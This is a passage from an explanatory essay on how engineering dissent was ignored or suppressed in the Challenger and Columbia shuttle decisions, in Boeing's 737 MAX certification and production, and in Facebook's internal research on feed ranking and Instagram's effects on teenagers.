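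That December, Marshall wanted to close old problems. Russell wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to close the O-ring problem, although his team was still trying to solve it. When Rogers asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request and that staff had recorded the closure by mistake. Marshall's tracking system showed the problem as closed five days before Challenger flew.

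### The teleconference of January 27

On the afternoon before the launch, Ebeling heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight. He gathered his colleagues, then called Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center. McDonald asked for charts and for Lund to be involved, because he wanted engineers, not program managers, to make the decision.

At 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol staff described their worry to Marshall in the first call. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood this as a recommendation to delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought it raised only questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program from Houston. Reinartz told the Rogers Commission that he had decided against it.

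The main call began at 8:45 and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The engineers relied mostly on a flight from January 1985, when the joints were at 53°F, the coldest so far. Hot gas had got past the primary rings on that flight and blackened the grease behind them. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had let through much more. Asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Lund closed by recommending against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

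Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then challenged the engineers' reasoning, saying that the data did not change the existing case for flying, that NASA had never had a minimum temperature for the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He also remarked on having to wait until April, a comment he later said people had quoted out of context. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

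Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer, but Thiokol muted its line for about thirty minutes. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again, but stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, then stopped too. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other vice president then made the decision without polling the engineers. According to Boisjoly, no engineer had spoken in favor of launching.

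The managers reasoned that a primary O-ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the secondary O-ring would hold if the primary failed. But NASA had officially stopped counting on the secondary as a backup in December 1982.

At about 11 p.m., Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He said that if something went wrong, he would not want to have to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two sides had resolved it. Aldrich, the launch director and Aldrich's superior in Washington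 all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objection. The launch director said that he would not have launched if he had known.

### Who had to prove what

Contractors normally had to convince NASA that their equipment was ready to fly. Boisjoly quoted a colleague as saying that in that night's meeting it was "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund, who had changed his vote, also said that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to Marshall, and that he did not notice until days later that the roles had switched. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the commissioners.

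Under the usual rule, managers launch only if the evidence shows that the chance of a joint failing catastrophically on a given flight is below the highest chance NASA is willing to accept. Under the reversed rule, they launch unless the evidence shows that the chance is above that limit. If the data are good, both rules usually lead to the same decision. If the data are too poor to show either, managers keep the shuttle on the ground under the first rule and launch it under the second, even though the engineers know the same amount in both cases.

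Lund's version was stricter still, because he wanted proof that *p* was close to 1, which nobody could have supplied. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's joints held even on the morning of the accident.

Marshall had reason to question the contractor's data, since such calls are held for that purpose and the engineers' case had gaps. Mulloy denied that he had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy thought the discussion was no more heated than many others. But nobody examined the case for launching as closely. For temperatures near freezing, Mulloy relied partly on two tests at 30°F, in which a ring had sealed in a laboratory device rather than an actual joint. When a commissioner asked about tests of the ring and putty together, the lowest temperature Mulloy could name was 40°F.

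### What the flight record could have shown

NASA's flight records contained better evidence than the engineers presented. Before the Challenger accident, seven shuttle flights had returned with heat damage to the O-rings in their field joints. The joint temperatures at those launches were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Damage seems to occur anywhere in that range, which is how the managers saw it, but the Rogers Commission notes that they compared only the flights with damage.

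The flights without damage change the picture. One earlier shuttle's boosters sank at sea, which leaves 23 flights to compare:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be scattered at random among the 23. The chance that they would include all four of the coldest, those launched below 65°F, would be 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or 1 in 253. This slightly overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because whoever picks 65°F as the dividing line has already seen the data.

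The cold flights stand out even after accounting for a change in leak testing that could also explain their damage. In early 1984, NASA raised the air pressure it used to test the field joints for leaks, which blew holes in the putty that let hot gas through. All four cold flights came after that change. Among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, all four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the other 11.

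Those damaged joints had all held, so damage did not necessarily mean disaster. Statisticians who reanalyzed the 23 flights in 1989 estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger flew. Waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2 percent. The 13 percent figure is rough because it depends on extending a curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight. Even so, it shows the effect of reversing the burden of proof. A shuttle with a 13 percent chance of failing will survive about seven launches in eight, so nobody could have proved that Challenger would fail. The same risk would have stopped the launch under the usual rule, which required proof that it was safe to fly.

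### Why the managers went ahead

One explanation is that the managers knew the danger and gambled. Feynman called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe landing made the next flight look less risky. The Rogers Commission agreed that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk, apparently because they had got away with it before. Several facts support this view. Marshall had recorded in its list of critical parts that a leaking joint could destroy the shuttle and its crew. Mulloy repeatedly signed waivers. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good secondary seal was "most critical", but that it was safe to keep flying.

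The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because a player knows the next shot may kill, whereas NASA's managers approved each flight believing it was safe. The managers' conduct on January 27 mostly supports this objection. Mulloy and Hardy gave their reasons in front of people who could dispute them, and Hardy would not overrule the contractor. They probably would not have acted this way if they had thought the joint might well fail.

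Vaughan's account explains the preceding years better, and also why the engineers' case sounded weak. They had helped to build the argument for flying. Boisjoly's main chart that night came word for word from an earlier presentation to NASA headquarters, and he testified that it set out the reasons for continuing to fly. He now had to use it to argue against launching. But the normalization of deviance explains the evening itself less well, because nobody had become used to launching at 31°F, and the engineers responsible for understanding the joint were saying so.

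According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia board's report that compares the two accidents, so the report is not independent evidence for her theory.

Argyris's theory of defensive routines does not explain the first half of the evening well, because the engineers stated their objection plainly and gave their evidence to people who could stop the launch. The theory explains what happened next better. Hardy told Thiokol that it was free to oppose the launch but that its opposition was appalling, which is a mixed message in Argyris's sense. After the break, everyone at Marshall knew that Thiokol had reversed itself within half an hour. Reinartz invited objections, but nobody asked what had changed or whether the engineers agreed.

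The theory also fits how bad news lost detail as it moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis for Marshall warned that cold made leaks past the primary O-ring more likely. At the top-level review, Marshall presented the matter in a single page that did not mention temperature. The Rogers Commission was troubled by Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself.

Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and Marshall's managers kept the dispute from people who might have decided differently. Their silence alone can't explain the launch, but if they had told Aldrich about the dispute, he would have had a chance to stop the countdown. No one on the call had the job of taking the objectors' side. The Rogers Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative.

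### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

The engineers said little about fear of punishment when they described that night. Boisjoly testified that managers had every right to hear an engineer out and then decide, and that there was no point in his doing any more. He had asked for a team in an angry memo in July 1985, and had got it. His career and McDonald's suffered later, after they had spoken outside the company.

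According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald found out at the launch that Reinartz had not passed on the engineers' concerns, and he told the Commission about the teleconference. He and Boisjoly then testified in detail. Thiokol took McDonald off his job and kept Boisjoly away from NASA. Both men believed the company was punishing them, which it denied. Rogers objected publicly, and U.S. Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts. Thiokol then reinstated McDonald, promoted him and put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

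Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, who went on medical leave in the summer of 1986 and never returned to his job. Two years later, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for his honesty. Thiokol gave the other man his job back only after a threat to its main source of business, even though everyone already knew that both men had been right about the joint.

### Columbia

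NASA launched the shuttle Columbia on January 16, 2003. After 81.9 seconds, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. When Columbia returned to Earth after 16 days in orbit, hot gas entered through the hole and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

Foam had hit shuttles many times, and NASA had come to treat the damage as something to fix by replacing heat-resistant tiles between flights. Foam had also come off this part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, on six earlier missions. In October 2002, a piece large enough to damage a booster came off. For the first time, managers recorded such a loss as a routine action rather than an anomaly, and they set a deadline for dealing with it that fell after the next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board connects this with NASA's determination to launch a space station module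 by February 19, 2004, on a schedule that had no slack left by the end of 2002.

Linda Ham, who chaired Columbia's mission management team, had attended the review that declared the foam safe and had not questioned it. Five days into the flight, she wrote to her superior, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She was mainly concerned about the next mission, which needed a justification for launching on time.

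Engineers wanted pictures of Columbia's wing. According to a NASA case study (2011), Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch photographs, asked Wayne Hale, a manager at Kennedy, to explore getting them from the Department of Defense. The accident board counted three separate requests and at least eight other missed opportunities, in findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now. According to a NASA slide presentation, shuttle program managers shut down all the requests. The shuttle program also apologized to the Defense Department because program staff had not gone through "proper channels".

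One request for pictures came from the Debris Assessment Team, more than 30 engineers assigned to judge the damage. Managers asked them to show a "mandatory need" without saying what would count as one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw the same reversed burden of proof as in 1986. This time the demand was also circular, because the engineers needed pictures to prove that the damage was serious enough to justify taking them.

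Rodney Rocha represented the structural engineers of the Johnson Space Center in Houston on the team. When he learned that there would be no pictures, he wrote an email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible. In it he cited the NASA posters that told staff to say so if something was not safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He later explained that he had already raised the matter and did not want to jump the chain of command. The belief that nobody should go over the boss's head, one of those Detert and Edmondson studied, kept him from sending the email.

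The team's doubts then faded, as Thiokol's warnings about cold had. Its presentation left out a slide about the need for better pictures. The team described its damage analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who received it thought it was rigorous, and his short spoken summary for Ham's team omitted the uncertainties. Meanwhile, a respected expert on tiles assured managers that there was no danger, though he had no particular expertise in the wing's front edge, which is made of a different material.

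The engineers could have made a stronger case even without pictures. A NASA case study (2013) works through a simple calculation that the team did not do. The result is a peak force of thousands of pounds, more than a panel on the wing's front edge could have withstood. With that figure, the engineers might have met the demand to show a mandatory need for the pictures.

### Why the pattern returned after reform

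NASA changed a good deal after Challenger, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that later decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA itself undid many of the changes. Budgets shrank, so NASA handed more work to contractors and cut the staff who checked it. It also cut safety staff, expecting contractors to take over their duties. The remaining safety staff depended on the program they were supposed to supervise, and the board found one person who held three safety positions at once. NASA's leaders still talked about safety, but their motto was "faster, better, cheaper". The board thought that employees had taken in both messages and had concluded from the cuts that the motto mattered more.

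Success also weakened the reforms. The shuttle flew 87 missions without a major accident, and each one made the system look sounder. The reforms added to this confidence, because people assumed that so many new panels and procedures must be working. One new procedure sorted problems by whether they fell within past experience, so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention than familiar ones, which included foam strikes.

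The Columbia board found no series of memos warning about foam like those engineers had written about Challenger's O-rings. Before the launch, few people at NASA seem to have seen the foam as a danger to the crew, so a rule protecting people who raise doubts would have helped little until the foam hit the wing. After that, engineers had many doubts but no authority to order a photograph. The board wanted NASA to have a technical authority independent of the shuttle program, and NASA later created one, along with a formal process for dissent.

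## Boeing: pressure on the engineers who certified the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came to approve the aircraft. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgments about motive deserve some caution, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and from interviews with the managers in charge.

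### Software that relied on one sensor

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and sat in a different place, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

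The plane had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one, which gave false readings on both accident flights. Each time the pilots brought the nose up, MCAS could push it down again, and it did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Pilots could stop it by flipping two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. A crew had done this on the same Lion Air plane a day earlier, on the advice of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The captain didn't mention using the switches in the maintenance log.

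In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Hours before the request, Boeing managers had approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer farther at low speed. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Transportation Committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the redesign's approval.

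### Employees who act for the regulator

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. Congress allowed delegation in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule extended it to whole organizations, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which an outside panel completed in 2024. Boeing has held such an authorization since 2009. More than 1,000 of its employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In this work, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it.

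There is a good argument for delegation, because the people who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it, and the FAA would struggle to hire others with the same expertise. But the arrangement gives one person two duties that can conflict. Thiokol's engineers had to persuade NASA, their customer, that their rocket was safe. A Boeing engineer acting for the FAA, known during the MAX program as an authorized representative, has to doubt Boeing's safety claim while depending on Boeing for a salary, a career and the next assignment. If the representative withholds approval, colleagues miss their deadline.

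A representative's duty is also limited to judging whether a design complies with the rules, and a representative may know of a danger that the rules do not require anyone to report. The House Transportation Committee documented four instances in which representatives on the MAX program failed to serve the FAA's interests, but conceded that not all of these instances violated FAA rules or guidance.

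### The price of simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. Michael Teal, the program's chief project engineer, described this to the committee's staff as a design objective. Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing had to cut the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million on Southwest's orders alone.

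Under the contract, Boeing would lose money if pilots needed simulator training, so an engineer who thought that MCAS made the MAX too unfamiliar to fly without it would have been challenging the business case for the plane as well as its design. Boeing's staff understood this. At a meeting in June 2013, they planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to this wording, and the committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA.

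The description made the regulator less likely to ask about MCAS, and nobody at that meeting had to lie about how it worked. The wording resembles the test lead's "known issue, with monitoring" in the invented chemical-plant example, except that here the audience was a government agency.

Managers also kept a clock counting down to the MAX's first flight in the conference room where they held technical reviews. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, called it an "excitement generator" but acknowledged that it was also there to remind people of the schedule. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock. That September, it gave an award to the technical pilots who had helped develop training that did not use a simulator. Employees could see which achievements Boeing rewarded, though none of this proves that anyone knowingly traded safety for money.

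### The ten-second test

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot flew a simulator in which MCAS activated when it should not have. The pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a condition within four seconds.

Between 2015 and 2018, the result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents on the requirements for MCAS. At least four authorized representatives knew of it, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of sharing the documents and said that the rules did not require it to.

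One pilot's slow response was a good reason to test more pilots, especially once the 2016 redesign made MCAS more powerful, though it does not establish how airline crews would perform. Boeing did not reevaluate the system after the redesign or analyze what would happen if one or more parts failed.

Employees still asked some of the right questions. In 2015, an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot during a test flight, a representative raised concerns about the effect of false sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Something close to this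 happened on both accident flights.

These engineers were willing to raise doubts with one another, but they got poor answers, and the matter ended among colleagues. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to it. He had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom reported to him. "[N]one of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said. NASA managers kept a dispute from the officials above them, but it is harder to identify anyone at Boeing who decided to keep the test result from Teal. Many people at Boeing each knew part of the story, and nobody was responsible for putting it together.

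### Curtis Ewbank's complaint

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who worked on flight-deck systems, argued for a feature called synthetic airspeed, which Boeing's 787 already had. An airliner normally measures its speed from air pressure. Synthetic airspeed is a second estimate that a computer calculates from other data, including satellite positioning and the angle of attack. Pilots can therefore also treat its sudden loss as a sign that an angle-of-attack sensor may have failed.

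In February 2013, a technical pilot objected by email that making synthetic airspeed standard on the MAX would probably jeopardize the directive to avoid simulator training. A year later, an internal Boeing document recommended adding it to the 737 at the next suitable software update, noting that the 737 was the only Boeing model that could not replace false air data on its displays with correct data. According to Ewbank's internal complaint, filed after the crashes, engineers proposed the idea to managers three times, and managers rejected it each time because of cost and the possible effect on pilot training. Ewbank later told a Senate committee that his manager had said in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Leverkuhn said that he first heard of the proposal from newspaper reports, and that the program sometimes turned down changes because of cost or schedule,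 or because the plane did not need them.

It is uncertain whether synthetic airspeed would have saved either flight. The House Transportation Committee thought it could have given the Lion Air crew another clue, but the Ethiopian crew diagnosed the problem correctly without it and still crashed. The episode is better evidence of how Boeing made decisions. Companies have to reject many good ideas, but managers rejected this one partly because it might require more pilot training. Boeing's goal of limiting training thus became an argument against safety equipment.

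Ewbank wrote in his complaint that fear of retaliation was high "despite all official assurances that this should not be the case", which suggests that he did not trust those assurances.

### Ed Pierson's warnings from the factory

Ed Pierson, a retired Navy captain, was a senior manager at the plant in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. In June 2018, Boeing was raising production from 47 planes a month to 52, and 38 unfinished planes stood outside the factory waiting for parts. On June 9, Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program. He wrote that the workers were exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading them to bypass established procedures, some deliberately and some without realizing it. He recommended temporarily shutting down the line and said he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane.

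Campbell answered early the next morning. He agreed that tired people should not be at work and wrote that quality came before schedule. It took Pierson more than five weeks to get a meeting. By Pierson's account, he told Campbell at the meeting that the military would stop work in such conditions, and Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Campbell later wrote that he was already acting on the concerns, but he did not name any measures. Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson took early retirement in August.

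After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and discussed his concerns with a company lawyer. In February 2019, he wrote to every board member, and none replied. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came less than three weeks later. Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and reported back to him. Pierson denied that Boeing had reported back. When the committee's chairman asked whether Boeing had slowed production in response to the 2018 warnings, Muilenburg said it had not.

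The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described caused either crash. Both crashes resulted from the design of MCAS and false sensor readings. Pierson was right to worry about the factory, but he did not predict the accidents. Nobody silenced him. In his first email, Campbell agreed with Pierson's principle while production continued, which left Pierson with little to argue against. If a manager had refused to stop the line and explained why, Pierson would at least have had a decision to appeal.

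### Pressure by Boeing's own count

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed the employees who did delegated work for the FAA. More than 520 took part. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress.

| Boeing's 2016 survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Had perceived undue pressure | 39% |
| Of those, had met more than one such situation | 80% |
| Worried about consequences if they reported undue pressure | 29% |
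| Understood the process for reporting it | 97% |

If these shares apply to everyone who took part, about 200 people had felt undue pressure, more than 160 of them repeatedly. The survey recorded perceptions, so it cannot show how often a manager meant to influence a finding. Some respondents blamed heavy workloads, the schedule or confusion about their two roles.

When members of Congress asked Muilenburg about the 39 percent, he pointed to the 97 percent who knew how to report pressure. But more than a quarter feared what might happen if they reported it, so further training in the procedure would have achieved little. John Hamilton, Boeing's chief engineer at the time, testified that Boeing trained managers in how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited and accepted the company's response to the survey.

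A representative who gave up on raising concerns within Boeing could not count on a more open culture at the FAA. In a draft survey from 2020, 49 percent of the FAA safety staff who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent cited fear of retribution as one reason people did not report them.

### What Boeing changed after 346 deaths

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. In January 2020, it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, abandoning the goal of avoiding such training, which had shaped many of its decisions. Engineers now reported to the chief engineer rather than to the business units, the board formed a safety committee, and in 2019 Boeing opened an internal reporting portal called Speak Up. It later moved the administration of delegated work away from the design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson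 to advise the people who do that work.

Congress ordered an outside review, and the FAA's expert panel published its report in February 2024 after a year of work and more than 250 interviews. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. It credited the reorganization with reducing the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but found that some remained, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing uses when it furloughs staff. Some employees who did delegated work for the FAA said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or changed their assignments without a request from them. Others still took direction from their old supervisors even after the reorganization. The supervisor who controlled an employee's pay could also be one of the reviewers in the yearly audit of that employee's work for the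 FAA.

Boeing managers who decided on employees' raises and discipline could also end up investigating safety reports from their own part of the company. Employees did not know which reporting system to use, doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous, and often never heard the outcome of a report. Most preferred to tell their manager, but the panel could not confirm that Boeing tracked or resolved the concerns managers heard. Boeing's slogan was "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw plenty of attention to speaking and little or none to seeking or listening.

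The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 percent of Boeing executives' annual incentive award for 2022. That figure excludes a long-term award that required them to complete safety training, and Boeing may have changed the formula since.

The panel's evidence is limited because it came mainly from interviews, Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees beforehand, and confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's internal documents out of the report. The briefings could have made employees more guarded, which makes their willingness to describe retaliation more striking. In a statement quoted in 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*, Boeing said it had taken important steps but "there is more work to do". The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (September 2024) accepted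 all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone.

### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which filled an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at the Renton plant had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded opening it.

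In June 2025, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. It also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems with that procedure. Silence does not explain this accident well, because no one recorded the removal and the next workers therefore had no reason to suspect that the bolts were missing. If anyone stayed silent, it was earlier, when Boeing and the FAA knew that people were not following the procedure and left it largely unchanged. Pierson had complained in 2018 that workers in the same factory were bypassing procedures.

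### John Barnett and Sam Salehpour

The accident drew attention to two Boeing employees who had objected to work on other planes. John Barnett, a former quality manager at the South Carolina plant that assembles the 787, said that Boeing had ignored defects, including metal shavings near wiring, and had punished him for raising them. He retired in 2017 and pursued a complaint under the federal aviation whistleblower statute. He died in March 2024 while in Charleston to give evidence in the case, and police concluded that he had killed himself. Boeing denied retaliating against him and said that it had reviewed and addressed the issues he raised. His family sued in 2025, blaming Boeing's treatment of him for his death, and Boeing settled.

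Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that Boeing had taken shortcuts when joining sections of the 787's fuselage, leaving gaps that could shorten the plane's life. He said managers had threatened him, excluded him from meetings and moved him to another program. Boeing called his claims about the 787's structure inaccurate, citing extensive tests and inspections, and said it prohibits retaliation.

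The engineering dispute and the employment dispute are separate in both cases. Salehpour could be right about how his managers treated him even if he is wrong about the gaps.

### The criminal case

In 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA officials who set pilot training for the MAX. The department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions for three years. The case concerned the same training decision that the Southwest discount depended on. In 2022, a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot and the only individual prosecutors charged.

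The department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In May 2025, the two sides reached a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion that spared Boeing a conviction. The judge dismissed the charge that November at the government's request, although he doubted that this served the public interest. Because the company was never tried, no court tested the evidence about how Boeing's staff came to describe MCAS as they did.

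The FAA's own assessments since then have been mixed. In September 2025, it proposed to fine Boeing about $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague doing work delegated by the FAA to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the colleague had found that the plane did not meet the standards. The alleged pressure came seven years and two reorganizations after the 2016 survey had measured the same conflict of duties. Also in September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that declare individual MAX and 787 planes safe to fly. It had stopped Boeing from issuing them after the crashes and a series of production defects.

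### Whether more reports mean more danger

In April 2024, Boeing said that reports from employees had risen by more than 500 percent since January compared with 2023, and presented this as progress toward a culture without fear of retaliation. Boeing may be right, because in Edmondson's hospital study the wards with the highest error counts were also the most open. But an increase in defects could also explain the rise in reports.

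A 500 percent rise means six times as many reports, which could come from employees noticing more problems, reporting a larger share of them, or both. If employees used to report one problem in ten, openness alone could explain the rise, because they would only have to report 60 percent. If they already reported half, that share could at most double, so the number of problems they noticed must have at least tripled. Even then, the planes need not have become worse, because people look harder after an accident and several may report the same fault.

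Boeing could estimate *r* by comparing employees' reports with defects that inspectors find independently. If inspectors found 40 defects and employees had already reported 10 of them, *r* would be roughly 25 percent, assuming that employees notice the same kinds of defects as inspectors. A rising share would be much better evidence of openness than a rising count, which can also go up when neither danger nor candor has changed. Boeing's employees preferred to take concerns to their managers, and those conversations often weren't recorded in the reporting system, so some of the new reports may describe concerns that employees had already raised in person.

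## Facebook: internal research on harm and who was allowed to see it

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, paid researchers to find out how its products hurt people. They posted their findings on an internal message board where colleagues could read and dispute them, and some of the work reached the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook's staff often combined what different people knew, which nobody at Boeing did with MCAS, but they had trouble getting anyone to act on their conclusions.

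Outsiders know this because Frances Haugen, a product manager who left in 2021, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to Congress, securities regulators and the Wall Street Journal. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told senators that only Facebook could look "under the hood" and asked them to open its data to independent researchers.

### The 2018 ranking change

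In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed, the personalized list of posts that users scroll through, would now favor exchanges with friends and family. He said these were better for people than passively watching videos. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in the documents that the company was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Staff feared that users would eventually leave.

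Facebook measured success by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. Comments in an argument earned the same points as comments in a friendly conversation. That fall, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts now did best. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If all of them counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

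Peretti had a business interest in the ranking, but Facebook's own staff reached similar conclusions. Data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Other researchers collected complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 percent. That estimate is weak evidence, since it gives the party an excuse for its own behavior. Facebook's tests provide stronger evidence. The formula boosted posts that were likely to be reshared in long chains, and when Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health topics, less false material spread.

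Facebook adopted that fix for those topics in the spring of 2020. In April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other content. She told colleagues afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

The subject was discussable by Argyris's standard, because staff raised it with the person who could decide. Zuckerberg overruled them, at least in part, and his condition made their argument very hard to win. The researchers doubted that MSI measured anything meaningful, but he judged their remedy by its effect on MSI. A change that prevents angry comments will lower a score that counts comments, even if the change works perfectly. Argyris would have called this single-loop learning, because Zuckerberg kept the goal fixed.

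Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, replied that people will exploit any ranking formula and that the company had a team to deal with this. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the researchers had claimed only that the formula rewarded divisive posts. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for such sensitive subjects, which is close to what a data scientist had written in an April 2019 memo.

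### Instagram and teenage girls

Facebook also owned the photo-sharing app Instagram and depended on it for teenage users. From 2019 to 2021, the company's researchers studied these users through focus groups, diaries and surveys. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted a slide that became famous: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

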